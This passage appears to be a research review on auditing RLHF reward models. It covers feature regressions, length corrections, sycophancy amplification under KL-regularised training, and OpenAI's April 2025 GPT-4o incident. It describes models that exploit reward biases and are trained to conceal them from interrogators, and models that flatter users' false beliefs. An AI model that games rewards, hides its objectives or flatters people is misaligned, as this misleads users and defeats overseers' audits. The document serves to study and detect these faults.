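Counterfactual pairs test only the features that an auditor thinks of. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, cast a wider net. They had GPT-4 mark each answer in the Anthropic dataset for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were ones that a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted

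r = α + Σ β·x + error

where r is the reward model's score, α allows for the prompt, and x is 1 if the answer has a given feature and 0 if not. Each β is the number of points that go with that feature when the other listed features stay the same.

They fitted this to two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model, one from before and one from after training on the Anthropic data. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, as the developers would have wanted. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Since it was higher before the model was trained on these raters' labels, it did not come from them.

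The trained model disagreed with 26% of the human labels. Where both versions disagreed with the raters, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with them. Both GPT-4 percentages exclude the 73% of pairs that GPT-4 could not separate. Some of the disagreements may therefore be raters' mistakes that the reward model did not absorb, but they may also be mistakes that GPT-4 and the reward model share.

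This kind of regression cannot establish causes. If eloquent answers tend to share some unlisted feature, the regression attributes that feature's effect to eloquence. Revel and colleagues add that they had no systematic way to decide which features to list, and that different language models sometimes labelled the features differently.

Other methods derive the list from the data. Fein and colleagues mention that Movva and colleagues analyse the preference data itself. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled text for surface patterns that predict the label. On a benchmark of human preferences, it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate patterns held up. The method cannot distinguish between text with no such patterns and text with only patterns it cannot express.

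Auditors can also look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network that splits a reward model's internal activity into many separate features. GPT-4o then labels each feature, for example as ethical considerations or mathematical reasoning, based on the texts that activate it. The label is a guess about what those texts have in common, so an auditor still has to check it with counterfactual pairs.

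*RewardExplainer* (2026) includes that check. It generated possible explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers and filtered them with counterfactual tests, which left six suspicious features, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar search by Wang and colleagues, who tested 17 candidate features on a leading reward model. The model rewarded ten that a language-model judge disliked, including an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which hardly any auditor would have thought of.

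Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested unexpectedly favoured some language models' styles over others'. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how likely each of ten language models was to produce it, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. A reward model with such a bias could prefer an answer because it resembles a familiar chatbot's writing.

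### Length corrections that fail in use

Finding a bias is easier than removing it. Fein and colleagues gave reward models maths problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer in two versions, of about 171 and 477 words. The older OpenAssistant model favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against long answers, often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one.

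Their own remedy is to average the model's internal activity for long answers and for concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that component before the model computes a score. This reduced the length bias and, with a different direction, the bias against hedging. It did not fix the bias toward agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor agreeing with users who were right.

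*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with that paper, compared this remedy with a simpler one by Huang and colleagues. The simpler method plots score against length for answers to many prompts, fits a smooth curve, and subtracts it. On the data that an auditor would normally check, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

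Best-of-N selection, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a quick factual question has answers of 50 and 150 words that both score 2, and an essay question has answers of 450 and 550 words that both score 6. Across all four answers, the score rises by about 0.94 for every 100 words, although length makes no difference within either question. Subtracting this length trend from the scores brings the overall correlation to zero, but it also puts the shorter answer 0.94 ahead on both questions. The correction has therefore introduced a bias toward shorter answers.

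Something similar happened in tests where each reward model chose among 64 answers to a prompt. On general questions, the average size of the correlation between reward and answer length within prompts rose slightly after the correction, from 0.103 to 0.116. One model's correlation went from 0.088 to −0.228, so its mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. With the correction, the chosen answers were judged worse for two of the five models, better for two and about the same for one. On maths problems, the share of correct answers among one model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

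The losses on general questions were under two points, and length can affect the measure used there. Huang's method ran on a default setting and wasn't tuned for each model. The remedy from Fein and colleagues did better overall. It improved the choices of four of the five models but made the fifth worse, with a 46.2% win rate against its uncorrected version.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that a fixed set of audit data cannot show whether a correction worked. It constructs four cases with the same audit data, reward model and correction, which differ only in the chatbot that the developer then trains. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds but shifts pressure onto another unwanted feature in the second, and fails in the other two. Even someone who knew the true reward of every answer in the audit data could not tell the cases apart. An auditor therefore has to test a correction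 on answers that the corrected reward selects, and check features other than the one the correction targets.

### Planting an error to test the auditors

When an audit finds nothing, the reward may be sound or the audit may be weak. Researchers can test the audit by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors find it. In 2025 Anthropic held an "auditing game" in which four teams investigated a chatbot with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt that chatbot from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise on it.

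They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is unsuitable. Next they trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. The model came to exploit the other five too, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this when questioned.

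After that last step, an automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the model and obtained almost no admissions, even when the interrogator was given the secret. In the original game, having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. In the replication, these methods hardly ever worked.

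Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimals or recommending films. But they already knew the biases, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word predictions before and after the extra training, and the words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases) and "AI". An auditor needs the earlier version of the model to do this.

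Success in this game may not carry over to unplanned errors. The planted biases were strange, specific and linked by a common theme, and the chatbot had read documents describing them. An unplanned preference for confident answers has no distinctive vocabulary and looks normal in any single answer. The chatbot had also acquired the false belief that reward models had the planted biases. The game therefore tested whether auditors could discover what a chatbot was pursuing, not whether they could find an error in a reward.

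To plant an error that more closely resembles an absorbed one, a developer could alter the training labels. They could take pairs of answers, one confident and one hesitant, on which careful judges split evenly, and change the labels until the confident answer wins 65% of the time. Auditors would then receive one reward model trained on the altered labels and one trained on the originals, without knowing which was which. Repeating this at 60% and 55% would show how small an error they can find. Any errors they report in the model trained on the original labels would give a rough idea of how often they raise false alarms, though that model may have real biases too.

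People can only plant errors they have thought of, and they will probably choose ones for which a test already exists. Missing a planted error is therefore strong evidence that an audit is weak, but finding one is only modest evidence that the audit would catch errors nobody has thought of.

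## What optimising a reward does to an absorbed error

A reward model that slightly favours a mistake does little harm while it only scores answers. But when a developer trains a policy to earn high scores from it, the policy may make the mistake far more often than raters preferred it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

### Flattery in the preference data

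Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, using the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dataset that Wu later corrupted. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a regression predicted the raters' choices from those features. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive. But they were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

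Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. With best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers, some kinds of flattery became less common, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often, and it more often praised texts that users said they liked. Some flattery was present before the reinforcement learning began.

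They also made a second version of the reward model, which scored each conversation with a request for truthful answers added. Selecting responses with the original always produced more flattery than selecting them with this version. The original could therefore reduce flattery compared with the starting model and still leave more of it than necessary.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and unusually persuasive flattering answers, each the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the flattering answer still scored higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

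Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less general than the 2023 result implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how much they agreed with the user. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

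Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An auditor therefore cannot assume that raters like flattery, and may be looking for an error of only a few points.

### How training enlarges a small gap

Developers usually train a policy to maximise its reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The best possible policy under this rule follows a standard formula:

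new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, the gap a reward model learns when 73% of raters prefer agreement. With λ = 0.5, agreement has a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and correction keeps its weight of 0.7, so the trained model agrees 2.22/2.92 = 76% of the time. If the developer halves λ to 0.25, agreement rises to 96% with the same reward and labels.

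Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from this formula and work out when flattery will increase. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. They prove that

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)]

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's answers. In the example, the covariance is 2.22 − 0.3 × 2.92 = 1.34, and 1.34/2.92 = 0.46, which is the rise from 30% to 76%. Flattery increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than corrections do.

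The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same reward with λ = 0.5 would raise agreement to only 7%.

When λ is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ. The direction then depends only on the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. With smaller λ, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and the mean gap can be misleading.

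### When raters' choices create the gap

A reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these across pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap between the two answers.

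Even if raters usually prefer agreement, optimisation won't necessarily make flattery more common. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are well written and beat any correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are clumsy and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24, so very weak optimisation would make flattery slightly rarer.

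Stronger optimisation has the opposite effect. At λ = 0.5 the clumsy answers have little weight, the well-written ones dominate, and agreement rises from 30% to 65%. An auditor who had checked only the mean reward gap would have predicted a fall. The reverse can also happen. In the paper's example, agreement has the higher average score, but a few corrections with very high scores dominate as optimisation strengthens.

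If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds reliably predict the sign of the gap only when they are large compared with the model's errors. The paper constructs a case in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels kinder or because they share the user's false belief. They conjecture that, if shared beliefs are a large part of the cause, people who rate answers to their own questions should produce rewards that favour agreement more strongly than those from independent raters. Chatbot Arena's larger margin on wrong moral claims fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

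### A penalty that stops the increase

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over corrections, the penalty is

max(0, λ·ln(m₁/m₀))

With a reward gap of 1, a penalty of 1 keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with clumsy answers, the penalty is 0.74. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that flatter no more than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy the developer would otherwise have trained.

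The guarantee is modest, since a model that started out agreeing with 30% of false beliefs will still do so. The penalty also requires a program that can identify both agreement and false beliefs during training. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy trained against the penalty may learn forms of it that the program misses. The paper doesn't test the correction, though it cites an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced flattery under best-of-N selection.

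### How common the gap is

Shapira and colleagues had a model generate 128 answers to each of several thousand prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. They instructed the model to support the user in 64 of the answers and to stick to the facts in the other 64. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had a higher average score than the factual ones, and this share was similar across the three reward models.

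The next experiment applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, flattery became more common where agreement had scored higher on average than correction, and rarer where correction had scored higher. The difference in average score therefore predicted the direction of the change, which is good support for the theory.

The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and the study did not control for length or tone. A counterfactual pair would better separate agreement from these other differences. Some prompts also have no false belief to correct. In one of the three examples printed in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

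### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

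OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behaviour, generally gave good results, and the small share of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the users' approval.

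Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes.

The episode does not prove that the thumbs signal caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, may have combined to cause it. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports the direct test, which would have been to train the same update without the thumbs signal.

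The episode is stronger evidence about the checks. Users' clicks supplied part of the reward, and users' reactions were then used to test the result. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, flattery will raise both measures, so the A/B test was not an independent check. The expert testers were closer to a reference judgement, although they had no specific measure of flattery.

### Testing at several strengths

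The formula for the trained policy implies that training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(gap/λ), so an auditor can test for a small gap by lowering λ to make it visible.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 52% of its comparisons with corrections. The reward gap is then ln(52/48) = 0.08. If the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good, a model that starts at 30% changes as follows:

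| Strength of optimisation | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% |
| λ = 0.5 | 33% |
| λ = 0.1 | 49% |
| λ = 0.05 | 68% |
| λ = 0.02 | 96% |

An auditor would need about 2,400 comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction to tell 52% from an even split in the labels, and few datasets have that many for one kind of false belief. Reference judgements on 100 answers from each model are more than enough to tell 68% from 30% in the models' behaviour, since the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points.

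Low values of λ are realistic. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used 0.005 in the main experiments of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. But the formula describes a policy that has fully adapted to its reward. Real training usually stops earlier, so the auditor can also compare versions saved at different points in one training run.

Best-of-N selection takes less compute because it needs no training, but it may be too weak to reveal a small gap. In this example, if variation in other qualities gives the scores a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 64 answers raises agreement from 30% to only about 34%.

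At each optimisation strength, reviewers who don't know which version wrote an answer should judge whether it agrees with something false. They should also see prompts in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would look like an improvement. The learned reward alone is not enough, because it rises with optimisation even when the training labels are badly corrupted.

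Testing a reward at several optimisation strengths is better than testing it at two, because quality may rise and then fall. In a numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 as optimisation gets stronger. An auditor who compared only the start and the end would see an improvement and miss the decline. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best stopping point depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, so a strength that was safe for one reward may be too much for another.

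Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured an error that grew during training. They trained a small model on scores from a language-model judge whose instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make the judge favour flattery. After 10 training steps, the rates of inappropriate agreement under the two kinds of instruction differed by only 0.34 percentage points. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The experiment used no human labels, so it shows how training enlarges a bias in a reward but not how often human raters introduce one.

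An error that does not grow during training may still be present. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two reward models and checked the results against larger reward models throughout. Neither of the two strongly rewarded or penalised following a user's wrong suggestion, and this kind of flattery was about as common after training as before. Other faults grew. Policies trained on one reward model invented details in response to 97–100% of questions about things that don't exist. Those trained on the other invented far less but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons, so a fault that grows under only one of them is probably due partly to the learner.

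### Tracing the growth back to the labels

A rise in flattery during preference training shows that the training encourages it, but not that raters preferred it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open language model trained directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, yet they found no example of this behaviour among about 260,000 preference pairs.

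In about half of the pairs, the developers had treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's without anyone judging either. The large model gave in to users far more often. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing their labels reduced this to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Measuring behaviour before and after training revealed the problem, which reading the pairs one by one would not have done.

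Flattery can also come from earlier training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Models with only pretraining already shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and shifted further if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give in to a bare objection mostly appeared later, but in one model family it was worst after training on written examples, and preference training then reduced it. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to measure the two behaviours separately.

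Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models more confident in their answers. A more confident model changes its answer less often, even if the user's suggestion influences it just as much. If the auditor can see the model's probabilities, it is better to record how far a suggestion moves them than to only count changed answers.

To test whether the labels cause the flattery, the auditor can obtain reference judgements on the same pairs, fit a second reward model to them, and train the same starting model against each reward at the same optimisation strengths. If flattery grows only with the original labels, the raters' judgements are the likely cause. If it grows equally with both, the cause is probably the starting model or the learner, unless the reference judgements contain the same error. The comparison is also useful when flattery falls, as it did under best-of-N selection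 with the Claude 2 reward model, because it may fall further with the reference judgements.
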